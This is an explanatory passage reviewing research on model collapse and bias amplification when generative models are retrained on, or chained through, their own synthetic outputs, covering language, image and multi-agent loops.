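A group with 70% of the data wins 78% of the votes. If the next model trained on those results, the group's share would rise to 88%, and then to 96% after another round. A group with exactly half would stay at half. Real generators do not hold votes, but the example shows how a modest error in one round of training could become large over repeated rounds.

Hakemi and colleagues trained models on unequal numbers of handwritten sixes and nines to test whether depth or size makes a model exaggerate an imbalance. The shallowest model roughly reproduced the proportions, and deeper ones exaggerated them. A shallow model with almost as many weights as the deepest one behaved like the small shallow model, which suggests that depth was responsible. After a single round of training, the deeper models' images were more varied by a standard measure but less representative of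 the training data, because the rarer digit appeared even less often.

This may help explain why pictures of women came to dominate in the CelebA loop. The explanation is tentative because Wyllie and colleagues used a different type of generator from Hakemi and colleagues, who did not retrain theirs on its own pictures.

### Political slant in generated news

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, looked for a similar effect in political views. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from outlets rated left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The trained model then produced a synthetic version of each article, block by block, and they trained the next model on these versions, continuing for ten generations. A separate classifier judged the slant of every synthetic article.

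Before GPT-2 was trained on the news articles, 46.8% of its output counted as right-leaning and only about 5% as left-leaning. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, which should have reduced the imbalance. It then climbed to 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off. With about 1,500 articles per generation, sampling error in the count explains only two or three points of that increase.

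Wang and colleagues did not run a copy that kept training on human articles alone, but when they kept 10% of the real articles in every generation, the right-leaning share ended at about 42%. So repeated training by itself doesn't seem to push GPT-2 to the right, and the increase probably came from relying entirely on synthetic articles.

The classifier's labels are harder to trust in later generations. It was trained on human journalism and performed well on it, but the synthetic articles became repetitive and were largely incoherent by the tenth generation. Wang and colleagues generated text without random sampling, which Drayson and colleagues later found caused the worst collapse. Perplexity improved as the articles got worse, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. This is another reason to doubt that the falling perplexity in the biography experiment reflects better text.

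One article that Wang and colleagues followed through the loop does suggest that the content changed. The original, from NBC News, discussed why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. By the fourth generation, the synthetic version praised him as "a man of action". But the first model, which had trained only on human articles, had already changed "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants".

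In a second experiment, all the human training articles came from centrist outlets. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though 10% of the real articles stayed in the training mix. Wang and colleagues count this as bias amplification that persists despite a remedy for model collapse. But because the human articles were all centrist, a model at 88% matches those articles better than one at 73%. It has become less representative only in comparison with a press that includes the left and the right.

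Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes of bias and collapse inside the network. Across 66 trained versions of GPT-2, they checked which of 9,216 neurons, the network's calculating units, had weights that changed in step with political slant or with text quality. They found 3,243 neurons linked to slant and 1,033 linked to quality, with 389 in both sets, and took the small overlap as a sign of different mechanisms. About 364 neurons would be in both sets by chance if the sets were unrelated, so the result fits the view that slant and quality change independently. It doesn't show that the two sets are specialised, however, and a correlation cannot show that any of these neurons caused the changes.

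### Would small languages and communities lose most?

None of these experiments followed a community with little written material online. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that such communities will suffer from model collapse first and most severely. They use the term "low-resource communities", which covers shortages of money and computing power as well as data.

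Part of the argument is that rare cases disappear by chance. An expression that occurs five times in a small language's training data could easily vanish within ten generations of retraining. In a language with a hundred times as much text, an equally common expression would occur 500 times and have almost no risk of vanishing. These estimates come from arithmetic for an idealised loop with no fresh human data, and nobody has measured the effect in a real small language.

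Jarvis and colleagues add that small languages may end up with a higher proportion of synthetic text. Generating text is cheap almost everywhere, so the volume of synthetic text may follow the number of speakers, whereas the volume of human text online depends more on wealth and internet access. In a hypothetical case where one language has nine human-written pages per speaker and another has one, adding one synthetic page per speaker to each would make synthetic text 10% of the first and 50% of the second. With other numbers, the language with less human text per speaker would still have the higher proportion of synthetic text, as long as the volume of synthetic text is proportional to the number of speakers.

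Replacing the lost human text could also be hardest for the communities that need it most. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write the training data for a large model would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They also use a theoretical model in which cutting error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. A community that can't afford more human writing might generate text just to keep its language visible in shared datasets, and so contaminate its own data.

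Automatic filtering may not solve the problem. Programs that try to detect synthetic text can mistake unusual human language for machine output. Simpler filters can also do harm. The word filter for one widely used web dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 offensive words, including pages where the targets of a slur had reclaimed it.

Jarvis and colleagues report only one new measurement in the paper, a preliminary one meant only to support their position. They used GPT-2 to score thousands of sentences in several languages. English and French had low perplexity, while Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexity, which they interpret as being closer to the tails of the distribution. When they added sentences generated by GPT-2, perplexity fell and the languages' scores began to overlap, which they interpret as a sign of homogenisation.

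Lower perplexity is weak evidence of collapse. A model's own sentences are usually easy for it to predict, so adding them tends to lower perplexity even if every human sentence remains. The experiment also mixed human and model-generated text but did not follow models through repeated retraining. The results shifted most for Swedish and Polish, although neither language is obviously short of written text.

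Small languages might fare better than the argument predicts. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that people usually tell a model which language to use. If a user asks for Albanian, the amount of Albanian in the output doesn't depend on how often the model would have chosen it unprompted. But dialects, uncommon expressions and minority views within Albanian could still disappear. Jarvis and colleagues also concede that if every language had the same proportion of synthetic text, the largest ones might initially suffer more, because the theoretical limit on improvement matters more as datasets grow. Unequal resources might also explain some of the growing gap between communities, with model collapse adding little.

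The claim that small datasets are vulnerable is therefore well supported in theory, but the claim that particular languages and cultures will lose most is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by retraining one multilingual model with the same proportion of synthetic text in each language and comparing each language with its own human-only control. A second run could use the proportions found online. Comparing the two runs would show how much of any difference comes from the amount of synthetic text and how much from the small size of the original data.

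## Why do some retraining loops stay stable?

Bias doesn't always grow when models train on synthetic data. Two sets of 2024 experiments on image models found no consistent increase. Both kept some human material throughout, which theory suggests matters a great deal for stability. A loop is most likely to stay stable if the training set keeps its human data, more human data keeps arriving, and each model closely reproduces the proportions in its training data. A stable loop can still be unfair, because it preserves any skew in the human data.

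### Two searches for growing bias

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) started with 2.77 million captioned photographs from the web. They gave the original captions to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used its pictures to replace 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs. They then trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each version of the collection.

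They compared how the model treated people of different genders, ages, ethnicities and skin tones, for example by testing whether it found the right picture for a caption equally often for women and men. In about half of the 12 comparisons, the gap between groups rose and fell without a clear trend. On the web photographs, the gender gap in finding pictures narrowed as the synthetic share grew, the skin-tone gap stayed about the same, and the age gap widened.

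Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models. They removed explicit references to a person's group from the captions and checked how well a classifier could still guess the person's skin tone, compared with captions written by people. For one model, this leakage score rose from 1.1 with real photographs to 3.1 with only synthetic pictures. For the other, it started and ended at 2.2 but dropped to 0.6 in between, so a change of two points may not mean much.

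The photographs may have been about as skewed as Stable Diffusion's pictures, in which case replacing them with those pictures would change little. In a labelled part of the collection, 3,166 photographs showed lighter-skinned people and 318 showed darker-skinned people. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in group scenes, which may have kept the next model from learning much about gender or age. If blurring explains some of the result, better image generators could make bias worse.

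This experiment covers only one turn of a loop, because Stable Diffusion never trained on its own pictures. The human captions also determined what each picture was supposed to show, such as a woman doctor, even if the generator would rarely have drawn one unprompted.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran complete retraining loops for up to ten generations in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. In each generation, they trained a new image generator on a mix of original and synthetic pictures, added its output to the mix, and trained several image classifiers on the result. They always kept the original pictures but discarded the oldest synthetic ones once the queue holding them was full.

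One dataset consisted of handwritten digits in three colours. Most classifiers became more accurate over the generations, and the main fairness measures stayed about the same or improved slightly. Bias did not grow noticeably faster when the starting mix of colours was uneven. There were exceptions, such as a classifier called VGG-19, which got much worse on some subgroups when the colours were uneven, although it had improved when they were even.

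The results were worse on small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes. The smallest classifier lost up to 20% of its accuracy over ten generations, but its largest accuracy gap between subgroups narrowed. Some of this apparent gain in fairness may come from the model getting worse at everything, as in the biography loop that ended close to its starting gap. Classifiers pretrained on another large image collection lost both accuracy and fairness faster.

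These loops were not fully unreviewed, because the method used automatic filtering and had people score the pictures and remove obvious fakes. The subgroups were mostly colours and kinds of object or animal. The experiment shows that bias need not grow in every loop, but these limits make it weak evidence about how unreviewed loops treat social groups.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the loops that collapse fastest, each batch of synthetic data replaces the previous training set. On the web, old pages usually stay up when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared these two arrangements in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

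Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. Later models got worse at predicting held-out stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first model or better when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. This held at sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 1.

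Having more data explains only part of the difference. In another version of the experiment, the training set grew just as quickly but contained only synthetic stories from the latest model, and performance still declined, though more slowly. The "real" stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment shows that keeping the original dataset helps preserve what was in it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

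Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ features. The first model trains on $T$ real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each model then relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next one. If $n$ is the number of models so far, the expected squared error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = e\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = e\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e, \qquad e = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

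Here $e$ is the first model's error. With replacement, every generation adds another $e$. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the model only $1/i$ as far. The squares of these fractions, $1/i^2$, add up to less than 1.65 however long the loop runs. The table gives the error as a multiple of $e$, including the case where the dataset grows but is entirely synthetic.

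| Number of models | Replace | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | about 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

As generated data accumulates alongside the original data, the original's share of the dataset shrinks towards zero, but the model's error stays bounded. *Collapse or Thrive* reports the same stability in three settings, including language models.

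Accumulation worked less well for faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on the celebrity photographs that Wyllie and colleagues had used. With replacement, the generators eventually produced essentially one face. The faces still varied in major features such as gender with accumulation, but the generators no longer seemed to produce less common details such as glasses. Error also kept rising with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement.

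Accumulating data slows a systematic error but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, with sampling at a temperature of 0.8, a group fell from 30% to 0.04% in ten generations. If the loop instead keeps every batch, all of equal size, the group still makes up about 21% of the training data by then. Its share would eventually approach zero, and stopping that decline requires new human data.

### How much new human data does a loop need?

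*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) calculates how far bias can grow when new human data keeps arriving. Suppose some photographs of women in hospitals could show either a nurse or a doctor, and people have tagged two thirds of them "nurse". A model that always picks the more likely tag will tag all of them "nurse", but one that picks tags at random in proportion to its training data will keep the share at about two thirds.

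In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the latest model labels $k$. Everything stays in the training set. The calibration error $\delta$ is the most by which the share of a given label in a model's outputs can differ, on average, from the share in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's outputs never differ from the human labels by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

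A simple argument gives the same result for a loop that has stopped changing. If the model's outputs are a distance $D$ from the human labels, the mixed training data is a distance $\frac{k}{m+k}D$ from them. Training adds at most $\delta$, so $D \le \frac{k}{m+k}D + \delta$, which rearranges to the bound. The full proof assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset and that the model affects only the labels, not the mix of photographs being labelled.

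Suppose people tag 30% of some ambiguous photographs "doctor" and the rest "nurse". A model learns these proportions perfectly but picks tags at a temperature of 0.8. One round of this can shift either tag's share by at most about 5 points, so $\delta$ is 5 points.

| Share of new tags from people | Largest possible shift | Long-run share the model tags "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 25.7% |
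| 50% | 10 points | 20.4% |
| 20% | 25 points | 7.9% |
| None | no limit | tends to 0% |

New human data stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. Even when people supply half of the new tags, the model ends up almost 10 points below the human figure. At a temperature of 1, $\delta$ would be zero in this idealised case, and any steady supply of human tags would keep the share at 30%.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

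The loop was much less stable when models had to describe who was doing an activity. In the activities the researchers selected, about 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. With an error of 20 points, the bound allows a shift of 40 points even if half of the new labels are human, which is too large to rule anything out. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when half of the new labels were human and 97% when a fifth were. Most of the skew had therefore appeared before any feedback. For activities that mostly showed men, the predictions also became more male.

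Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2 complete sentences, some of them toxic, for 13 rounds. With random sampling, the share of toxic completions started and ended at 14.5%. With beam search, it fell to 11.5%. The human text was about 23% toxic, so the beam-search loop became less representative of its data while producing less harmful text. Beam search also more than doubled the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. This exceeded the bound they had calculated from the first model's calibration error. That figure can be too low, and nothing guaranteed that a language model using beam search would stay well calibrated.

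### Can a small amount of synthetic data still do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these stability results. It finds that even 1% synthetic data can cause model collapse, and that mixing in real data doesn't prevent it unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mix of real and synthetic examples. The synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. With enough data, the extra error from using them is approximately

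$$p^2\,C$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share of the data and $C$ is the error of a model trained only on synthetic examples. More data doesn't reduce this extra error as long as $p$ and $C$ stay the same. At 50% synthetic data it is a quarter of $C$, at 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth.

Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that larger datasets stop improving the model, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that errors grow without limit over the generations. A model whose error levels off just above zero has collapsed only in the first sense. With 1% synthetic data, the damage would matter only to a developer whose model had only tiny errors otherwise.

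The two papers also make different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. In the loop that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse, the first model's error shrinks as the number of real examples grows, so its synthetic labels improve. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the rule generating the synthetic labels stays equally wrong as the dataset grows towards infinity. Their assumption better describes a model with a tendency that more data doesn't correct, such as always choosing the most likely word.

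*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a similar persistent error in diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. The analysis assumes that a fixed share of every training set is new real data, but the error from stopping generation early is alone still enough to make the models drift from the distribution of the real data.

Dohmatob and colleagues predict that larger models can be harmed more by poor synthetic data, although this may reverse once a model is very large relative to its dataset. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to large ones, which could do better or worse.

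### Stability preserves the original skew

All of these results measure how far a model moves from its human data, not whether that data represents anyone fairly. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) treats these as separate questions.

In their loop, every round adds new real data and new synthetic data to everything collected so far. They assume that the model would approach the true distribution if it trained on ever more real data. Its distance from the truth would then shrink in proportion to $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. If a fraction $\alpha$ of each round's new data is real, they prove that the distance in the mixed loop shrinks at least as fast as

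$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p$ and $\alpha$ are equal. The model still reaches the true distribution, but a small real share can make progress extremely slow. When $\alpha$ is the limiting factor, halving this error bound takes 4 times as many rounds if half the new data is real, and 1,024 times as many if a tenth is.

The same proof shows that if the human data has a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. For example, if 91% of the nurses in every new batch of human biographies are women, as in the biography experiment, the model's output settles at 91%. This matches the human data but is 6 points above the worldwide figure of 85%. Nothing in the loop can reveal the error, because all the human data it receives has the same bias.

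Better data can correct the bias over time. Wang, Niu and Li prove that if the bias in new human data shrinks in proportion to $t^{-q}$, the distance from the truth shrinks at a rate set by the smallest of $p$, $q$ and $\alpha$. But an accumulating dataset keeps the old biased examples, along with synthetic copies of them. Suppose that new human biographies suddenly match the worldwide figure, and that each model reproduces its training data exactly. To halve the 6-point error, the dataset must then grow fourfold if half of the additions are human, or about a thousandfold if a tenth are. A developer could speed up the correction by giving old examples less weight, but would risk losing rare cases that appear only in them.

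In a language experiment, Wang, Niu and Li retrained a model with about 125 million weights for 50 rounds. With no real text, the diversity of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text in each round, the output stayed diverse, and the model kept getting better at predicting Wikipedia articles it had not trained on. However, they tested the correction of bias only in simulations with simple numerical data. Their theory also doesn't directly cover the training objective that most language models use, or loops in which people select and edit the outputs before publication.

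### What kind of loop is the web?

Web pages are a major source of training data, and many now contain synthetic text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive by the month they first appeared. A detection program classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

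That figure covers only new sites, but a developer who downloads the web also gets old ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers both, using a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages from snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training. After correction for detector errors, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

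The web therefore looks more like an accumulating loop with new human data than like the loops that collapse quickly. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, a model's calibration error grows by a factor of at most 1.5 if 35% of new data is synthetic, and at most 5 if 80% is. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that all the synthetic data comes from a single line of models, while synthetic text on the web comes from many different models. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a mixture degrades models in the same way.

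Synthetic text could also narrow the range of content without causing collapse. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no statistically significant evidence that writing styles converged or factual errors became more common as the AI share rose.

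Visokay and colleagues estimate that the synthetic share of web text is 11.6% on the most central sites, those with the most links from other important sites, and 27.5% on the least central. A developer can therefore avoid some synthetic text by favouring central sites. But the least central sites are largely those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, so this could also remove many ordinary people's writing from the training data.

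Synthetic text was also more common on English pages than on pages in other languages taken together. This counts against Jarvis and colleagues' prediction that smaller languages will have a higher synthetic share, but the average across other languages could hide small ones where the share is high.

These figures exclude synthetic data that developers make deliberately. Dolezal and colleagues expect the state of the web to matter mainly for pre-training, because post-training mostly uses newly generated data or data from environments in which a model practises tasks. This data isn't already mixed with decades of human web pages, so whether a post-training loop resembles replacement or accumulation depends on which older examples the developer keeps and how much new human data it adds.

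## What happens when outputs are fed back without retraining?

Outputs can drift even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose one model describes a photograph in 50 words and another draws a new picture from that description. The description leaves out most of the photograph, so the second model fills the gaps with whatever its training made likely. When the first model describes the new picture, it includes some of these additions as if they had been in the original.

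Feeding outputs back without retraining can't cause model collapse by itself, because no model is learning from them. But it can change who appears in the outputs. A single pass may be enough, because one description of a photograph can omit every clue to who was in it.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows where a chain like this ends up. The paper models how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, a process called iterated learning. Each learner hears some utterances, chooses a language that could have produced them, and produces new utterances for the next learner.

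Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. All the learners have the same prior. After seeing data $d$, a learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis $h$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities. If $P_{n-1}(j)$ is the probability that the previous learner picked hypothesis $j$, the next learner picks hypothesis $i$ with probability

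$$P_n(i) = \sum_d P(i \mid d) \sum_j P(d \mid j)\,P_{n-1}(j)$$

The inner sum is the chance that the previous learner produces data $d$. The outer sum combines all the ways data could lead the next learner to $i$.

Suppose the previous learner's choice follows the prior, so that $P_{n-1}(j) = P(j)$. The inner sum is then $P(d)$, which cancels the $P(d)$ in Bayes' rule. That leaves $P(i)$ multiplied by the sum of $P(d \mid i)$ over all possible data, which is 1, so the next learner's choice also follows the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't go round in a fixed cycle. The original evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

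They illustrate this with two languages, A and B, each with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree on about half the objects. Each learner sees one speaker respond to one object. Suppose speakers make mistakes 5% of the time and the prior probability of A is 60%. If the languages agree about the object, the response gives the learner no evidence, so the learner picks A with probability 60%. If they disagree, a response that fits A raises that probability to 97%, and one that fits B lowers it to 7%. The table shows how likely later learners are to pick A.

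| Learner | If the first speaker used A | If the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76.1% | 35.9% |
| 2nd | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| 3rd | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| 5th | 60.4% | 59.4% |

By the fifth learner, it hardly matters which language the first speaker used.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. In the same example, the chain settles at about 95% for language A, as it would for any prior between 50% and 95%. A mild preference becomes a strong one, much as it does when a retraining loop samples at a low temperature.

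The analogy with generative models is loose. A trained model has no explicit list of hypotheses and probabilities, and many loops combine two models with different tendencies, so there may be no single prior for the chain to converge to. Still, if the weights and settings stay fixed and each output depends only on the one before, the loop is a Markov chain, the kind of process Griffiths and Kalish analyse, and its starting point stops mattering under the same conditions. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the final mix of outputs will match the training data, or even what the models would produce from a fresh prompt, so researchers have to run the loop to find out.

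### Lighthouses, cathedrals and palaces

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) started with 100 one-sentence scenes that a search program had selected for their variety. Stable Diffusion XL drew each scene. LLaVA, an image-description model, then described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers repeated this cycle 100 times for each scene at each of seven temperature settings for the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

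One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The pictures changed from a politician-like figure with a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

Hintze and colleagues measured the drift with a score that compares the meanings of two texts, where 0 means identical and 1 roughly means unrelated. The final descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 away from the original prompts. Much of the movement came early, and the steps had levelled off in size after about 20 rounds. Higher temperatures produced larger steps, but the runs still ended with similar subjects. The researchers grouped all 700 final descriptions into 12 motifs, which they call "visual elevator music" and which include stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

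The count of 12 groups is somewhat uncertain. The sorting method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers stopped adding groups when another one no longer improved the fit much. This procedure found 12 groups in the pooled descriptions but between 14 and 20 at each separate temperature, even though the pool contains all of those descriptions. Hintze and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the temperatures share the same endpoints, but it may also show that the method gives only a rough count. They report no comparable count for the 100 starting scenes, so it is unclear how much variety was lost, although the repeated lighthouses and cathedrals are easy to see.

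The researchers combined four image generators with four describing models and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting scenes. All 16 pairs converged towards groups of similar images, though the groups varied slightly from pair to pair. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved at each step, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. All four generators might still preserve content poorly, but to about the same degree.

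Hintze and colleagues also continued some runs for 1,000 rounds but did not analyse them systematically. The images usually stayed much the same after the first 100 rounds. Some later switched to a different generic theme, according to Scimex's summary of the study for journalists, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. A Markov chain can behave this way if it stays in one region for a long time but can still leave.

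Hintze suspects that the motifs reflect what people like to photograph, since the models learned from millions of such pictures. Nobody has tested this by repeating the loop with models trained on different pictures. The researchers also told LLaVA to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have contributed by favouring storms and cathedrals over ordinary scenes. They tried longer descriptions too, but their score cannot fairly compare texts of very different lengths.

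In a similar experiment, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that pictures drifted away from the originals but did not converge on the same content. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o to describe each picture and DALL-E 3 to draw a new one from the description, for 40 generations. The experiment began with 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. The original subject was still present in 68% of the pictures after 10 generations and in 40% after 40. In one run, a child playing with a frisbee on a beach had disappeared by the fifth generation, and by the 19th the picture showed robed figures gathered under a cosmic mandala.

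Conde and colleagues found that pictures from different runs did not become more alike, whether they compared the images or the words in the descriptions. This suggests that the runs were not converging on the same few themes. The image score is sensitive to small visual changes, so it might rate two quite different pictures of a cathedral as unalike, but the word comparison is harder to dismiss. The runs were also shorter than those of Hintze and colleagues. They drifted even though GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens about each picture, so very short descriptions can't be the only cause of drift, but they may help to explain why the other loops ended on the same themes.

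### Which people appear in the pictures?

Neither experiment measured how the loop affected the depiction of different social groups, and a loss of variety doesn't by itself show which groups became less represented. In the loops that Conde and colleagues ran, people were among the subjects most likely to survive, remaining in about 80% of the pictures that descended from photographs of people. But Conde and colleagues did not record whether the pictures still showed the same kinds of people.

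Dogan and colleagues did record this. They used photographs from PHASE, which shows everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, which consists mostly of close-up faces. A version of LLaVA described each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a new image from the description. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, but their main results come from a single pass.

| Subject and collection | Group | Starting photographs | After one pass |
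|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, PHASE | Younger people | 20.0% | 65.1% |
| Dance and music, PHASE | Younger people | 33.1% | 85.8% |
| Happiness, PHASE | Female-presenting | 50.4% | 77.2% |
| Happiness, RAF-DB | Female-presenting | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Anger, PHASE | Female-presenting | 14.5% | 57.4% |
| Dance and music, PHASE | Female-presenting | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Sports, PHASE | Female-presenting | 9.3% | 19.9% |
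| Happiness, RAF-DB | Asian-presenting | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Happiness, RAF-DB | Black-presenting | 8.2% | 19.7% |

(The paper's text gives the RAF-DB percentages for happy women in both collections, but its counts imply the lower figures shown here for PHASE.)

The descriptions explain much of how this could happen. Most used neutral words such as "person" or "they", even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman, and few mentioned age or ethnicity, so the image generator had to supply these details itself. Similarly, when the evidence in the two-language example fits both languages equally well, the learner can rely only on the prior.

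The drift follows the models' associations, which need not favour the socially dominant group. Men's share fell in every gender row of the table. Some of these changes match a stereotype, such as the idea that women are more emotional, but others don't, as when the share of women in the sports pictures doubled. The changes in ethnicity were mixed. Among the happy faces, the share of Black-presenting people rose while Asian-presenting people almost disappeared, and the surprised faces went from 86% to 98% white. In the PHASE pictures, most of the changes in skin tone were small.

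All the changes in the table move the pictures away from the starting photographs. If the pictures are instead compared with an even split between men and women, the sports pictures improved and the happy faces got much worse. The near disappearance of Asian-presenting people is harder to excuse by choosing a different reference, because more than half of the world's population lives in Asia.

The sizes of these shifts are less certain than their directions. People labelled the starting photographs, but a LLaVA model labelled the generated ones. If LLaVA tends to label faces as younger or more feminine than people do, some of the apparent drift comes from the change of labeller. Dogan and colleagues don't report having LLaVA label the original photographs too, which would have tested this. The change of labeller alone seems unlikely to explain the fall from 16% to less than 1%, or the rise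 from 23% to 66%.

The results also don't show bias growing from one round to the next. Dogan and colleagues stopped after one pass because successive descriptions in a smaller test were already very similar. But two nearly identical descriptions of "a person smiling" can produce a man in one round and a woman in the next, so similar wording doesn't prove that each group's share of the images has stopped changing. If the descriptions contain no information about gender, theory suggests that the first pass causes nearly all the skew, but clues such as clothing could make it keep growing. In the smaller test, which ran five rounds from a text prompt for each of seven emotions, most of the people were young, white and female-presenting, but there were too few pictures to show a trend.

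The pass had mixed effects on how well LLaVA recognised what people were doing or feeling. For sports, accuracy rose for both men and women, but the gap in men's favour grew from 4 to 8 percentage points. For happiness, the gap in women's favour shrank from 11 points to 5 in PHASE but grew from 2 to 7 in RAF-DB, where accuracy fell from above 80% to around 50% for both men and women. So a shift in who appears in the pictures doesn't predict whether a model will treat those people less equally.

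The missing details seem to cause much of the drift, so including them might be a simple remedy. Dogan and colleagues suggest stating the group in the prompt, among other measures, but they did not test whether this keeps the shares stable. This approach would not help with traits that nobody thought to list.

### When models talk to each other

When pictures are generated in a loop, each step uses only the latest output. Models that talk to each other can also respond to what happened earlier, so a group of them can develop a preference that none of them shows alone.

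In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen models independently picked a name from a short list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each model was given the results of its own recent rounds but no information about the whole population, yet the population came to agree on one name. Some names won much more often than others, even when the individual models had shown no initial preference between them.

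A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose new players choose names A and B equally often and repeat a name after a match. After a mismatch, they choose A with probability 60%, whichever name they used before. In a large population, A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 89% after ten. A test of the models' first choices would find no bias, because they favor A only after a mismatch.

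This matters for fairness testing, since developers usually test models one at a time. The experiment shows that the winning convention need not reflect the individual models' initial preferences. The names in the game were arbitrary, though, so it doesn't show that a population of models would converge on a stereotype. Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough minority of models that always used another name could overturn an established convention.

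These effects matter to social scientists who use conversations between models to simulate public opinion. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues that the models' biases may make simulated debates unrealistic. Models also converse outside the laboratory, for example on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents that store memories may carry habits from one conversation into the next.

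Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests, reports a case of convergence. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them an open-ended instruction with no task. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then typically moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual themes, and some conversations ended with emoji or near-empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

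The open-ended instruction made drift easier because it gave the copies no subject to stick to. In separate safety tests, about 13% of conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns, even though the model had a specific task or role. Conversation length also mattered. When the copies could end the conversation themselves, they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual stage.

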